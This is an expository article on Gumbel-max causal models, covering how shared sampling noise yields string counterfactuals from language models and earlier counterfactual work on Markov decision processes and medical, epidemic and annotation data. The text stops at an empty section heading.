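# Gumbel-max causal models of language model sampling and the generation of string counterfactuals

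## How a language model samples a word, and what a counterfactual asks of it

A language model is a computer program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. To produce text, the program draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats the process with the longer text. Two runs from the same opening therefore usually produce different continuations. A Gumbel-max causal model puts all of the chance in this process into a separate table of random numbers, called the noise, drawn from a Gumbel distribution. Once the noise is fixed, the language model's probabilities determine every word. This gives a definite meaning to the question of what a particular text would have been if the language model had been different and the noise the same, which the usual description of a language model leaves open. The text that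 answers this question is called a string counterfactual, where a string is a sequence of symbols.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used a Gumbel-max causal model to ask whether a simulated hospital patient who died would have lived under a different treatment. Two groups independently applied the approach to language models in 2024. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, asked how a story would have continued if its main character had been given another name. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, asked how a sentence would have read if someone had edited the model before it generated the sentence.

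### Tokens, logits and the draw

A language model processes text as tokens, which include words, pieces of words, numbers, punctuation marks, and a special token that marks the end of the text. At each step, a neural network takes in the opening text (the prompt) and any tokens generated so far, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate, much simpler component, the sampler, draws one token from that distribution. The new token joins the text, and the process repeats until the sampler draws the end token. Engineers call this autoregressive generation because each step uses the output of earlier steps.

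The network does not produce probabilities directly. It turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and a final linear step turns that list into one score for each token, the logit. A function called the softmax converts logits into probabilities. If $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j)}.$$

The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so only the differences between logits matter. The logarithms of the probabilities can therefore replace the logits. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and the end token, each calculated from the text before it.

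Suppose a model has received the words "The Louvre is in" and only three tokens can follow. The model gives Paris a probability of 0.7, Rome 0.2 and London 0.1. Out of a hundred runs, about seventy will continue with Paris.

Users can make the draw more or less random with a setting called temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (Huijben, Kool and colleagues, 2021) shows that the distribution concentrates on the most probable token as $T$ approaches zero and flattens towards equal probabilities as $T$ grows without limit. In the Louvre case, $T = 0.5$ would raise Paris from 0.7 to about 0.91, and $T = 2$ would lower it to about 0.52. Many systems also limit which tokens can be drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens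 for their combined probability to pass a threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such rules as part of the computation before the draw. For top-k, they set the logit of every excluded token to a large negative number and then sample as usual.

### Three levels of causal question

The three probabilities after "The Louvre is in" (0.7, 0.2 and 0.1) describe how often each city comes up, but not how the sampler picks a city on a particular occasion. How it picks doesn't matter for most purposes, but it does for causal questions.

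The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) matches them to seeing, doing and imagining. An associational question concerns what we can infer about one thing from observing another, such as what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. An interventional question concerns the result of an action, such as whether my headache will go away if I take an aspirin. A counterfactual question concerns how something that has already happened would have gone under different conditions, such as whether my headache, which went away after I took an aspirin, would have gone away without it.

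All three levels of Pearl's causal hierarchy apply to language models. An associational question is how often texts that mention the Louvre also mention Paris. An interventional question is how often a model will continue "The Louvre is in" with "Rome" if an engineer edits it. A counterfactual question is what would have appeared in place of "Paris" in a particular string from the unedited model if the engineer had made the edit beforehand. Ravfogel and colleagues complain that language model researchers often use Pearl's vocabulary loosely, and that work on modifying a model's internals mostly answers interventional questions even when it uses the word "counterfactual".

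Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all causal systems, complete data on one level of the causal hierarchy are not enough to answer every question on the levels above it. For example, a perfectly run drug trial gives the survival rates with and without the drug, but it does not establish whether a particular patient who took the drug and lived would have died without it.

Answering a counterfactual question requires a model of how each outcome comes about. The standard tool is the structural causal model (SCM), sometimes called a structural equation model. It consists of background variables that nothing inside the model determines, a probability distribution over them, variables of interest, and a function for each variable of interest that computes its value from its direct causes and background variables. All randomness comes from the background variables, so once their values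 are fixed, the functions determine the variables of interest.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the definition with a game in which someone rolls two dice out of sight and announces only their sum and their difference (the value of die one minus that of die two). The dice are the background variables, and addition and subtraction are the functions. Observing the sum can give information about the difference. A difference of zero has probability 1/6, but it is certain if the sum is two, because both dice must then show one.

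The same game can show how a counterfactual calculation runs. *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) sets it out as an algorithm in three steps, to which Pearl gave the names abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer the noise. Start from the probability distribution over the background variables and update it on what actually happened.
2. Change the model. Replace one or more of the functions with new ones.
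3. Recompute. Run the altered functions on the background variables inferred in step 1.

Suppose the announced sum is 7 and the difference is 1, so the dice show a four and a three. If the rules had called for the product of the dice instead of the difference, the product would have been 12. Without the step of inferring the dice, the calculation would answer an interventional question, because the dice would be fresh and their product could range from 1 to 36, with an average of 12.25. Inferring the dice without changing the rules answers an associational question.

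The answer to a counterfactual question is in general a probability distribution, which reflects the remaining uncertainty about the noise. If the players had heard only that the sum was 7, six rolls would be equally likely, and the product would have been 6, 10 or 12 with a probability of one third each.

This procedure depends mainly on the assumption that the background variables keep their values in the imagined world and only the functions change. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) states this assumption and quotes Pearl's description of the procedure as enforcing the altered condition "with minimal change of mechanisms". People sometimes reason differently and take "if the sum had been 8" to mean that the dice would have fallen differently under unchanged rules. This is the backtracking reading that gives the paper its title. The work on language models uses Pearl's reading throughout.

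### The Gumbel-max trick

To turn a language model into an SCM, someone has to write the sampler's draw as a fixed function of the probabilities and some noise. The Gumbel-max trick does this in one line. Draw an independent random number $G_i$ for each token $i$ from the standard Gumbel distribution, add it to that token's logit, and take the token with the largest sum:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \,(\ell_i + G_i).$$

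The standard Gumbel distribution has the distribution function

$$F(x) = P(G \le x) = \exp(-\exp(-x)).$$

The standard Gumbel distribution is skewed to the right, so large positive values are more common than large negative ones. Its mean is about 0.577 and its variance is $\pi^2/6$. A computer can sample from it by drawing a uniform random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculating $-\log(-\log u)$. For example, $u = 0.5$ gives 0.37, $u = 0.9$ gives 2.25, and $u = 0.1$ gives $-0.83$.

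The token with the largest sum is token $i$ with exactly the softmax probability $p_i$. Huijben and colleagues illustrate this with a conference poster session where, on average, eight students and two professors arrive per hour, independently and at random moments. The probability that the first visitor is a student is 8/(8+2), or 0.8. The proof shows that sampling with Gumbel noise is the same kind of race, in which the token with the largest sum arrives first.

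Let $E_i = \exp(-G_i)$. For any $t > 0$, the event $E_i > t$ is the same as the event $G_i < -\log t$, which has probability $F(-\log t) = \exp(-t)$. So $E_i$ behaves like the waiting time for a visitor who arrives at an average rate of one per hour. Now write $\theta_i = \exp(\ell_i)$. Because

$$\ell_i + G_i = -\log\!\left(\frac{E_i}{\theta_i}\right),$$

the largest sum belongs to the token with the smallest value of $E_i/\theta_i$, and $E_i/\theta_i$ is a waiting time at rate $\theta_i$, since it exceeds $t$ with probability $\exp(-\theta_i t)$. The probability that token $i$ arrives first is the probability that it arrives at time $t$ while all the others are still on their way, added up over all $t$:

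$$\int_0^\infty \theta_i e^{-\theta_i t} \prod_{j \ne i} e^{-\theta_j t}\, dt \;=\; \theta_i \int_0^\infty e^{-t \sum_j \theta_j}\, dt \;=\; \frac{\theta_i}{\sum_j \theta_j} \;=\; p_i .$$

This is the softmax. Ravfogel and colleagues give a longer proof that integrates over the Gumbel density directly, and near the end they make the same change of variables to waiting times.

Dividing all the logits by $T$ and then adding Gumbel noise picks the same token as leaving the logits alone and adding the noise multiplied by $T$. Lowering the temperature is therefore equivalent to shrinking the noise, and at zero the sampler always picks the token with the largest logit.

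### A string as a function of logits and noise

A string needs one draw per position, so it needs a fresh row of noise for each position, with one number in the row for every token in the vocabulary. Write $U_t(w)$ for the noise that belongs to token $w$ at position $t$, and $\ell(w;\, w_{<t})$ for the logit of $w$ after the earlier tokens $w_{<t}$. Then

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\ell(w;\, w_{<t}) + U_t(w)\,\big].$$

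If the whole table of noise is fixed in advance, the string generated from a given prompt is a deterministic function of the model and the table. The prompt determines the logits at position 1, and these together with row 1 of the table determine the first token. The prompt and first token then determine the logits at position 2, which together with row 2 determine the second token, and so on until the end token is selected.

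Ravfogel and colleagues build an SCM on this equation. Its background variables are the entries of the noise table, and its functions connect the model's parameters, logits and tokens. Since a string has no maximum length, they extend the definition of an SCM to allow infinitely many variables, provided that tracing causes backwards always ends. Chatzi and colleagues set a maximum length, so they don't need the extension. An intervention in Ravfogel and colleagues' SCM can overwrite a token in the text or replace the parameters to produce a changed model, and in both cases the noise stays the same.

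In an example of the second sort of intervention, Ravfogel and colleagues edited the language model GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome. The probabilities here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. After "The Louvre is in", the original model gives Paris 0.7, Rome 0.2 and London 0.1, and the edited model gives Paris 0.3, Rome 0.6 and London 0.1.

The table below shows both models run on two different draws of noise, with log probabilities as logits. Each of the last two columns gives the logit plus the noise. Within each draw, a model samples the token with the largest sum.

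| Draw | Token | Noise | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paris | 0.10 | **−0.26** | −1.10 |
| A | Rome | 0.90 | −0.71 | **0.39** |
| A | London | 0.40 | −1.90 | −1.90 |
| B | Paris | 1.50 | **1.14** | **0.30** |
| B | Rome | 0.20 | −1.41 | −0.31 |
| B | London | 0.40 | −1.90 | −1.90 |

The original model continues with Paris in both draws. Had the edit been in place, draw A would have given Rome, but draw B would still have given Paris, because its noise for Paris is large enough to make up for the logit that the edit lowered. Identical strings can therefore have different counterfactuals, depending on the sampling noise, which a reader of the strings does not see.

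### What the two lists of probabilities leave open

The interventional question is how often the changed model continues with Rome. The answer is six times in ten, which can be read from the model's probabilities or estimated by drawing many new samples.

The counterfactual question is whether a string that did continue with Paris would have continued with Rome under the changed model. The answer would be 0.6 again only if the two models' draws were independent. In general, it depends on the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each pair of outcomes (Paris from the original model and Rome from the changed one, Paris from both, and so on). The two lists give only each word's total probability under each model.

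A hundred strings from the original model might be split into 70 with Paris, 20 with Rome and 10 with London. Each has a counterpart from the changed model, and the counterparts must total 30 with Paris, 60 with Rome and 10 with London. In one arrangement, 30 of the Paris strings keep Paris, 30 switch to Rome and 10 to London, while the 20 Rome strings stay the same and the 10 London strings switch to Rome. In another, 60 of the Paris strings switch to Rome and 10 to London, and the other 30 strings all switch to Paris. Both arrangements give the required totals, though it is odd for an edit towards Rome to switch Rome strings to Paris, as the second does. The probability that a Paris string would have had Rome is 30/70, about 43%, in the first arrangement and 60/70, about 86%, in the second.

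These are also the limits, because at most 30 of the changed model's 60 Rome strings can come from strings that did not have Paris, so between 30 and 60 must come from strings that did. Any value from 43% to 86% is consistent with both lists, and sampling more from each model separately would not narrow the range. Specifying a sampling mechanism gives a single value, because running the two models on the same noise fixes how often each pair comes up. Gumbel noise is one of several mechanisms that reproduce the same probabilities, so the counterfactual answer depends on which mechanism is chosen, while the interventional answer does not.

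### Why pair each string with its own counterfactual

If we sample one text from the original model and another from the changed model, using the same prompt, some of the differences may be due to chance rather than to the change. Even two independent draws from the original model after "The Louvre is in" agree with probability 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, so they disagree 46% of the time. If ten tokens in a row were as uncertain as this one, two strings sampled independently from the original model would match in full about once in five hundred attempts.

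A draw from the original model and a fresh draw from the edited one disagree 66% of the time. Only 40 points of that disagreement are unavoidable, because the edit moved 0.4 of the probability from Paris to Rome and left everything else where it was. The other 26 points come from using fresh randomness for the second draw. Under shared noise, an unchanged model reproduces its own string exactly, so any difference within a pair comes from the intervention. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore describe a string and its counterfactual as a minimal pair, a term from linguistics for two expressions that differ in a single respect. Here that respect is the model, and the texts may differ in many places, because once one token has changed, every later logit depends on the new token as well as on the edit.

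Chatzi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a made-up exchange about a favourite colour. The original reply names blue and adds that it is the colour of the sea. When someone replaces "blue" with "purple" and the model continues with fresh randomness, the reply instead thanks the user for asking and returns the question. The thanks can't be attributed to "purple", because the model also thanks the user when it continues with fresh randomness from the unaltered "blue". When the model continues from "purple" with the original noise, the reply still says where the colour occurs, but now calls it the colour of lavender.

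Setting the temperature to zero removes chance, because both models then always pick their most probable token. Ravfogel and colleagues note that many studies of interventions do this. But the comparison covers only one string per prompt, and it cannot start from a string that the model sampled, though models in use ordinarily produce text by sampling. In the Louvre case, it would show Paris changing to Rome and leave out the three runs in ten in which the changed model still gives Paris.

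Paired samples are for questions about individual cases. The share of continuations with Rome, or the average length of a reply, can be estimated from enough fresh samples without pairing. Oberst and Sontag wanted pairs so that a doctor could compare a patient's record with the course the same patient would have taken under another treatment, and judge whether the difference was believable. For language models, a reader can likewise compare a sentence with the one an edit would have produced in its place, and check for unintended changes. If the string already exists, this also requires the noise that produced it, which must either have been stored at the time or be inferred afterwards from the tokens.

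## Counterfactual trajectories in Markov decision processes, 2018 to 2022

Before anyone applied Gumbel noise to text in this way, researchers used it to study sequences of decisions, such as the treatment of a hospital patient over several days. Such a sequence is usually modeled as a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step, a decision maker chooses an action, and the process moves at random to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each step also gives a numerical reward. For a patient, the state could be a set of vital signs, the action a drug, and the reward +1 for discharge and −1 for death. A rule for choosing actions is a policy, and the full record of one run is a trajectory or episode. In a partially observable MDP, the decision maker observes the state only incompletely and chooses based on everything observed so far.

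A Markov decision process (MDP) does not determine the answers to counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who got worse on drug A would have recovered on drug B. A language model's next-token probabilities after "The Louvre is in" have the same limitation.

### Replaying a puzzle with a known set of rules

Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, wrote a partially observable MDP as an SCM. Each random step becomes a fixed function with its own noise,

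$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ the action and $U_t$ the noise. They show that such a function always exists. For a finite number of states, it is enough to line up the possible next states along the interval from 0 to 1, give each a stretch as long as its probability, draw $U_t$ uniformly from the interval, and move to the state whose stretch contains it. The policy is another function in the SCM, so a change of policy is an intervention that replaces this function and leaves the noise alone.

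Their example is Alice, who took the better-paid of two jobs despite an awkward feeling at the interview and now wonders how the other job would have turned out. The properties of the two companies are the noise, because her choice doesn't affect them. She can infer something about those properties from what she has learned since then, and imagine making the other choice with the same companies.

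Buesing and colleagues estimate how much reward a new policy would earn, using episodes recorded under an old one. They infer the noise behind each recorded episode, run the new policy on that noise, and average the rewards. They prove that this average is unbiased if the model is correct. The noise inferred from one episode does not follow the original noise distribution, but averaging over all the episodes that the model could produce recovers that distribution.

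Buesing and colleagues tested the method on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes three boxes onto three targets on a ten-by-ten grid. The player can't pull a box, so a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. At every step, each tile outside the player's immediate surroundings looked empty with probability 0.9. Each recorded episode consisted of 50 random moves. The researchers supplied the true rules of movement, so a neural network only had to learn what starting levels look like. When the network generated levels from scratch, many had no solution, and the estimated rewards were far off. When it inferred each level from a complete recorded episode, the estimates were accurate. The usual model-free method, which gives more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would be likely to produce, had relative errors above 0.8 because a random player's moves rarely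 resemble a trained player's.

This setting avoids the hard case, in which every step has its own noise and the record doesn't reveal it. Medical treatment is such a case, because a drug may help a patient on one day and fail on the next. A push in Sokoban always has the same effect, so the only chance outside the player's own choices lies in the starting level, and 50 steps of observation reveal nearly all of it. The level determines what any other sequence of moves would have done, so rival causal models can't give different answers. Buesing and colleagues also needed only the average reward of a policy, which is an interventional quantity.

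### Two orderings of the same four states

Oberst and Sontag wanted to generate individual counterfactual trajectories in processes with random transitions. They begin with an example in which the construction that assigns each outcome a segment of an interval gives two different answers to the same counterfactual question.

Suppose a patient can be in one of four states tomorrow. Under the treatment the patient received, the probabilities of states 1 to 4 are 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2. Under an alternative treatment they are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The patient ended up in state 2. The stretches can lie along the interval in any order, and the table shows two.

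| Order of states | State | Stretch under the actual treatment | Stretch under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.5 to 0.8 | **0.25 to 0.5** |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 1 | 0 to 0.25 | none |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2 | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.5 to 0.7 | **0.25 to 0.75** |
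| 1, 2, 4, 3 | 3 | 0.7 to 1 | 0.75 to 1 |

In both orders, a patient in state 2 must have had a noise value between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative treatment, that value leads to state 3 with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and to state 4 with the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Each answer is certain within its own model, and both models exactly reproduce the outcome probabilities under both treatments, so no trial of the treatments could show which is right.

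The answer "state 3" is also strange. The alternative treatment makes state 3 less likely (0.25 instead of 0.3) and leaves state 2 as likely as before, yet this patient moves from 2 to 3. The patient moves only because the drop in state 1's probability shifts every later interval to the left. Oberst and Sontag looked for a condition that would exclude such answers.

### Monotonicity and counterfactual stability

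For outcomes with two values, epidemiologists already had a condition called monotonicity. Under this condition, if a treatment raises the probability of survival, it kills nobody who would have survived without it. Oberst and Sontag call this assumption plausible but untestable.

Monotonicity can narrow a range of possible counterfactual probabilities to a single value. For example, suppose 80 of 100 patients would survive with a drug and 50 would survive without it. Monotonicity here means that the drug never kills a patient who would have lived without it. The 80 survivors then include all 50 who would have survived anyway, so the other 30 survive because of the drug, and the probability that a given survivor needed it is 30/80, or 37.5%. Without the assumption, the drug could kill up to 20 of those 50 and save up to 50 other patients, so the probability could be anywhere from 37.5% to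 62.5%.

Monotonicity doesn't apply directly to four states, because "higher" has no meaning for them. Oberst and Sontag's replacement, counterfactual stability, compares the factors by which the intervention multiplies each probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability of outcome $i$ under the actual conditions and $p'_i$ its probability under the altered ones. An SCM satisfies counterfactual stability if, whenever $i$ is the observed outcome and $j$ is any other,

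$$\frac{p'_i}{p_i} \ge \frac{p'_j}{p_j} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P(\text{counterfactual outcome is } j \mid \text{observed outcome is } i) = 0.$$

The outcome can switch from the observed $i$ to $j$ only if the intervention multiplied $j$'s probability by a larger factor than $i$'s. If no such $j$ exists, the counterfactual outcome is certain to be $i$.

With two outcomes, stability implies monotonicity. If treatment raises the probability of survival from $p$ to $p'$, then $p'/p \ge 1 \ge (1-p')/(1-p)$, so stability forbids a switch from survival without treatment to death with it. In the four-state example, the corresponding ratios are 0 for state 1, 1 for state 2, about 0.83 for state 3 and 2.5 for state 4. A patient observed in state 2 can therefore stay there or switch to state 4, but cannot switch to state 3.

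### Why Gumbel noise satisfies stability

Oberst and Sontag then propose applying the Gumbel-max trick to the next state, which satisfies stability for any set of probabilities. The mechanism adds independent Gumbel noise $g_i$ to each $\log p_i$ and moves to the state with the largest sum. The counterfactual is computed with the same noise, but with $p'$ in place of $p$.

The proof supposes that a switch from $i$ to $j$ does occur and works out what this implies about the probabilities. Since $i$ is the observed outcome, its sum was larger than $j$'s:

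$$\log p_i + g_i > \log p_j + g_j.$$

Since $j$ is the counterfactual outcome, its sum is larger than $i$'s after the change, with the same noise:

$$\log p'_i + g_i < \log p'_j + g_j.$$

Subtracting the upper inequality from the lower one cancels both noise terms and leaves

$$\log p'_i - \log p_i < \log p'_j - \log p_j, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{p'_i}{p_i} < \frac{p'_j}{p_j}.$$

A switch from $i$ to $j$ thus requires $j$'s probability to have grown by a larger factor than $i$'s, which is the stability condition.

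The argument relies only on the noise staying the same and being added to the log probabilities. The Gumbel distribution gives each outcome the right probability before and after the change.

In the four-state example, Gumbel noise keeps the patient in state 2 with probability 77% and moves them to state 4 with probability 23%. In the waiting-time form of the trick, the patient stays if state 2 has the shortest waiting time under both treatments. The probability of this depends on the larger of the two relative rates, $p_j/p_2$ and $p'_j/p'_2$, for each other state $j$. These are 1 for state 1, 1.2 for state 3 and 2 for state 4, so state 2 has the shortest time under both treatments with probability $1/(1+1+1.2+2)$, or about 0.192. Dividing by 0.25, the probability that the patient was in state 2 originally, gives 77%.

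The order 1, 2, 4, 3 also satisfies stability in this example, and under that order the patient is certain to switch to state 4. The order violates stability for other changes, such as moving 0.1 of probability from state 1 to state 3. Still, the example shows that stability alone does not determine the answer when there are more than two outcomes. In the Louvre example, stability narrows the possible share of Paris strings that would have had Rome from 43–86% to 43–57%, and Gumbel noise gives 53%.

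Oberst and Sontag knew of no other mechanism that satisfies stability and can reproduce every set of probabilities, but they didn't prove that none exists. The counterfactual probabilities from Gumbel noise can look unintuitive, as in a small MDP given in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

### Dividing a policy's gain among patients

With a causal model in hand, Oberst and Sontag can spread the average difference between two policies over the recorded episodes. Let $\tau$ be an episode recorded under the old policy, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, $u$ the noise, and $\tau_{\text{new}}(u)$ the episode that the new policy produces from the same noise. For patients whose first observation was $o$,

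$$E_{\text{new}}[R \mid o] - E_{\text{old}}[R \mid o] \;=\; \int p_{\text{old}}(\tau \mid o)\; E_{u \mid \tau}\big[R(\tau_{\text{new}}(u)) - R(\tau)\big]\, d\tau .$$

The left side is the expected gain from changing the policy. For the right side, we take each recorded episode, draw noise that could have produced it, replay the new policy on that noise, and record the change in reward. If the model correctly describes the process behind the records, these changes average out to the expected gain. The proof is close to the one by Buesing and colleagues. It uses the facts that the noise has the same distribution under every policy and that drawing the noise directly is equivalent to drawing an episode first and then the noise behind it.

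The total on the left doesn't depend on the causal model, but how it is divided among the episodes does. Suppose the old policy withheld the invented drug from 100 patients, of whom 50 died. Under monotonicity, the new policy would have saved 30 of the dead and harmed none of the survivors. At the other extreme, it would have saved all 50 of the dead and killed 20 of the survivors. The net gain is 30 lives in both cases, but a doctor reviewing the affected patients would receive very different lists.

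To replay an episode, Oberst and Sontag need Gumbel noise that is consistent with what happened at each step. They can draw noise repeatedly and discard every draw that would have led to a different next state, or use a faster method that draws only consistent noise.

### The sepsis experiment

Their experiment uses their own simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each patient has four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose) and can receive three treatments (antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation). A patient dies when at least three vital signs are outside the normal range, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is +1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if neither happens within 20 steps. One patient in five has diabetes, which makes glucose fluctuate more.

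Oberst and Sontag represented the doctor with a near-optimal policy, computed with full knowledge of the simulator, that took a random alternative action 5% of the time. They recorded 1,000 patients under this policy, removed glucose and diabetes from the records, estimated the transition probabilities of an MDP from the remaining data, and computed the best policy for that MDP. They deliberately made the learned policy worse than the doctor's by using few patients and leaving out two important variables.

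The next table gives the average reward per patient over 100 repetitions of this procedure, with the range that covers 95% of the repetitions. The last column is for a version in which the records kept glucose and diabetes.

| Quantity | Glucose and diabetes hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's policy, as recorded | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) | 0.31 (0.27 to 0.35) |
| Learned policy, estimated by reweighting the same 1,000 episodes | 0.61 (−0.42 to 0.99) | 0.58 (−0.23 to 0.92) |
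| Learned policy, estimated by reweighting 1,000 fresh episodes | 0.32 (−0.92 to 0.99) | −0.04 (−0.94 to 0.80) |
| Learned policy, estimated by simulating the learned MDP | 0.81 (0.57 to 0.96) | 0.58 (0.37 to 0.73) |
| Learned policy, actual reward in the simulator | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.05) | −0.19 (−0.41 to 0.00) |

Simulating the learned MDP made the learned policy look far better than the doctor's, when it was far worse. Hidden variables were not the only cause, since the policy also did badly when the records were complete. With complete records the MDP has 1,440 states instead of 144, and 1,000 patients are few for estimating so many transitions. Oberst and Sontag say they can't tell how much each factor contributed.

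Averaging the counterfactual episodes, five per patient, gave a similarly optimistic estimate. Counterfactuals drawn from a model average out to the model's own prediction if the recorded episodes follow the model's distribution. Oberst and Sontag had estimated their MDP from the same 1,000 episodes, so the two estimates were close, as expected. They can differ when a model fits the records badly, as the network that made up Sokoban levels did. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derived bounds on Gumbel-max counterfactuals that hold across a set of candidate MDPs instead of a single estimated one.

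The individual episodes were more informative than the average. Oberst and Sontag sorted the 1,000 patients by what happened to them (death, discharge or neither) and by what most often happened in their five counterfactual episodes. About 10% had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the learned policy. This is a bold claim about particular patients, so a doctor could check it against their charts.

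Oberst and Sontag examine one of these patients, who died in the record. In all five counterfactual episodes, the learned policy stops treatment early and the patient soon goes home. The chart, which still contains the glucose readings, shows dangerously low glucose at several of the steps where the learned policy would have stopped treatment. The learned MDP had no glucose variable. Because dangerous glucose levels are fairly rare, its estimates made discharge very likely whenever treatment stopped and the other three vital signs were normal, an error the policy had learned to exploit.

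Shared noise helped identify a patient for whom the model's prediction and the record disagreed sharply. It also kept the counterfactual episodes identical to the record until step 2, when the learned policy first chose a different action. But the experiment doesn't test whether Gumbel noise gives the right counterfactual for any patient. It was also a demonstration on a problem that Oberst and Sontag had deliberately introduced, and no doctors reviewed the charts.

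### Therapy sessions, epidemics and second opinions

Most of the next applications came from Manuel Gomez Rodriguez's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany. In *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021) start from a recorded episode, rather than a given new policy, and look for the few changes to its decisions that would have most improved the outcome.

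For each step of the episode, the method draws 1,000 sets of Gumbel noise consistent with the observed transition and counts where every other state and action would have led under the same noise. These counts give transition probabilities specific to that episode. An algorithm then works backwards from the last step. For every state and every number of changes still allowed, it compares the recorded action with the best alternative, which uses up one change. This produces the best policy that departs from the recorded actions at most $k$ times.

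Tsirtsis and colleagues applied the method to 73 patients from a clinical trial of therapy for depression. The state was one of five levels of severity, and the action was one of 11 themes for the weekly session. For most patients, the best changes would have helped only modestly, which suggests that the therapists' choices were close to the best available under this model. For one patient, up to three changes would have improved the average outcome by 9.5%. The suggested changes came mainly around the time the patient began to get worse, and mostly replaced cognitive restructuring, which works on a patient's patterns of thought, with behavioural activation, which aims to get the patient doing things again. One of the psychologists behind the trial found this sensible, because restructuring is very hard when symptoms are severe. Her opinion supports the recommendation, but a clinician might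 give the same advice for any severely depressed patient, so it is little evidence for or against using Gumbel noise. Tsirtsis and colleagues write that the usefulness of their explanations "crucially depends" on the choice of causal model.

*Counterfactual Temporal Point Processes* (Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez, 2021) moves from discrete steps to events that can happen at any moment, such as infections. A standard way to simulate such events is to generate candidates at a constant high rate $\lambda_{\max}$ and accept each one with probability $\lambda(t)/\lambda_{\max}$, where $\lambda(t)$ is the rate of real events at time $t$. The paper models each acceptance as a Gumbel-max choice between yes and no. With only two outcomes, monotonicity holds, so lowering the rate can remove infections that happened but can't turn a rejected candidate into an infection. Real data contain no rejected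 candidates, so the method samples plausible ones at the rate $\lambda_{\max} - \lambda(t)$.

Noorbakhsh and Gomez Rodriguez used this method on an outbreak of Ebola simulated on a network of 8,000 people, with parameters fitted to the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016. In the counterfactual outbreaks, a vaccine that was 90% effective could not have cut infections by more than 70% if fewer than 20% of people had received it. A vaccine that was only 60% effective would have cut them by more than 95% if over 80% had received it. They acknowledge that no observation or experiment can validate their counterfactuals.

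Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2022), in *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*, found a setting where counterfactual predictions can be tested against data. Suppose one doctor has examined a patient, and we want to know what another doctor would have said. If doctors form their opinions without talking to each other, asking the first doctor doesn't change the second's opinion. We can therefore answer the counterfactual question from cases that both doctors judged, by looking at what the second said when the first gave a particular opinion.

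The model gives each expert separate probabilities but groups similar experts together, so that experts in the same group share the same Gumbel noise and different groups have independent noise. Two experts are similar if their answers never violate stability on the cases they share. For example, if one surgeon is generally more likely than another to operate and less likely to choose any other treatment, the first should operate on every patient the second would operate on.

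The test used a public set of photographs in which many people had each labelled the main object. After filtering, 114 people remained, with 1,257 images for fitting the model and 303 for testing it. Fitting the model revealed 352 violations of stability, and the algorithm sorted the people into 15 groups, seven of which had only one member. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted one person's label from another's.

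| Method | All pairs | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise shared within groups | 66.8% | 79.9% | 45.1% |
| Image features and the other person's label, no causal model | 62.0% | 66.0% | 55.2% |
| Image features only | 48.9% | 51.3% | 45.1% |

Within groups, shared Gumbel noise predicted much better than the alternatives, which is the most direct evidence from this period that the assumption can describe real choices. Across groups, it did no better than the image features alone, because independent noise carries no information from one person to another. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested only one data set, and the 352 violations are a reminder that two decision makers may or may not share noise.

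The same group brought the method to language models in 2024, when Chatzi and colleagues replaced the patient's next state with the next token. The sepsis study estimated its transition probabilities from 1,000 patients, whereas a language model computes its probabilities exactly, so an error like the one about glucose can't arise at this step. The stability property still holds. If a sampler chose token A over token B when their probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, it would choose A again at 0.7 and 0.3. An intervention can replace the observed token only with one whose logit rose by more, or fell by less, than the observed token's.

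## Whether Gumbel noise is the right mechanism, 2021 to 2025

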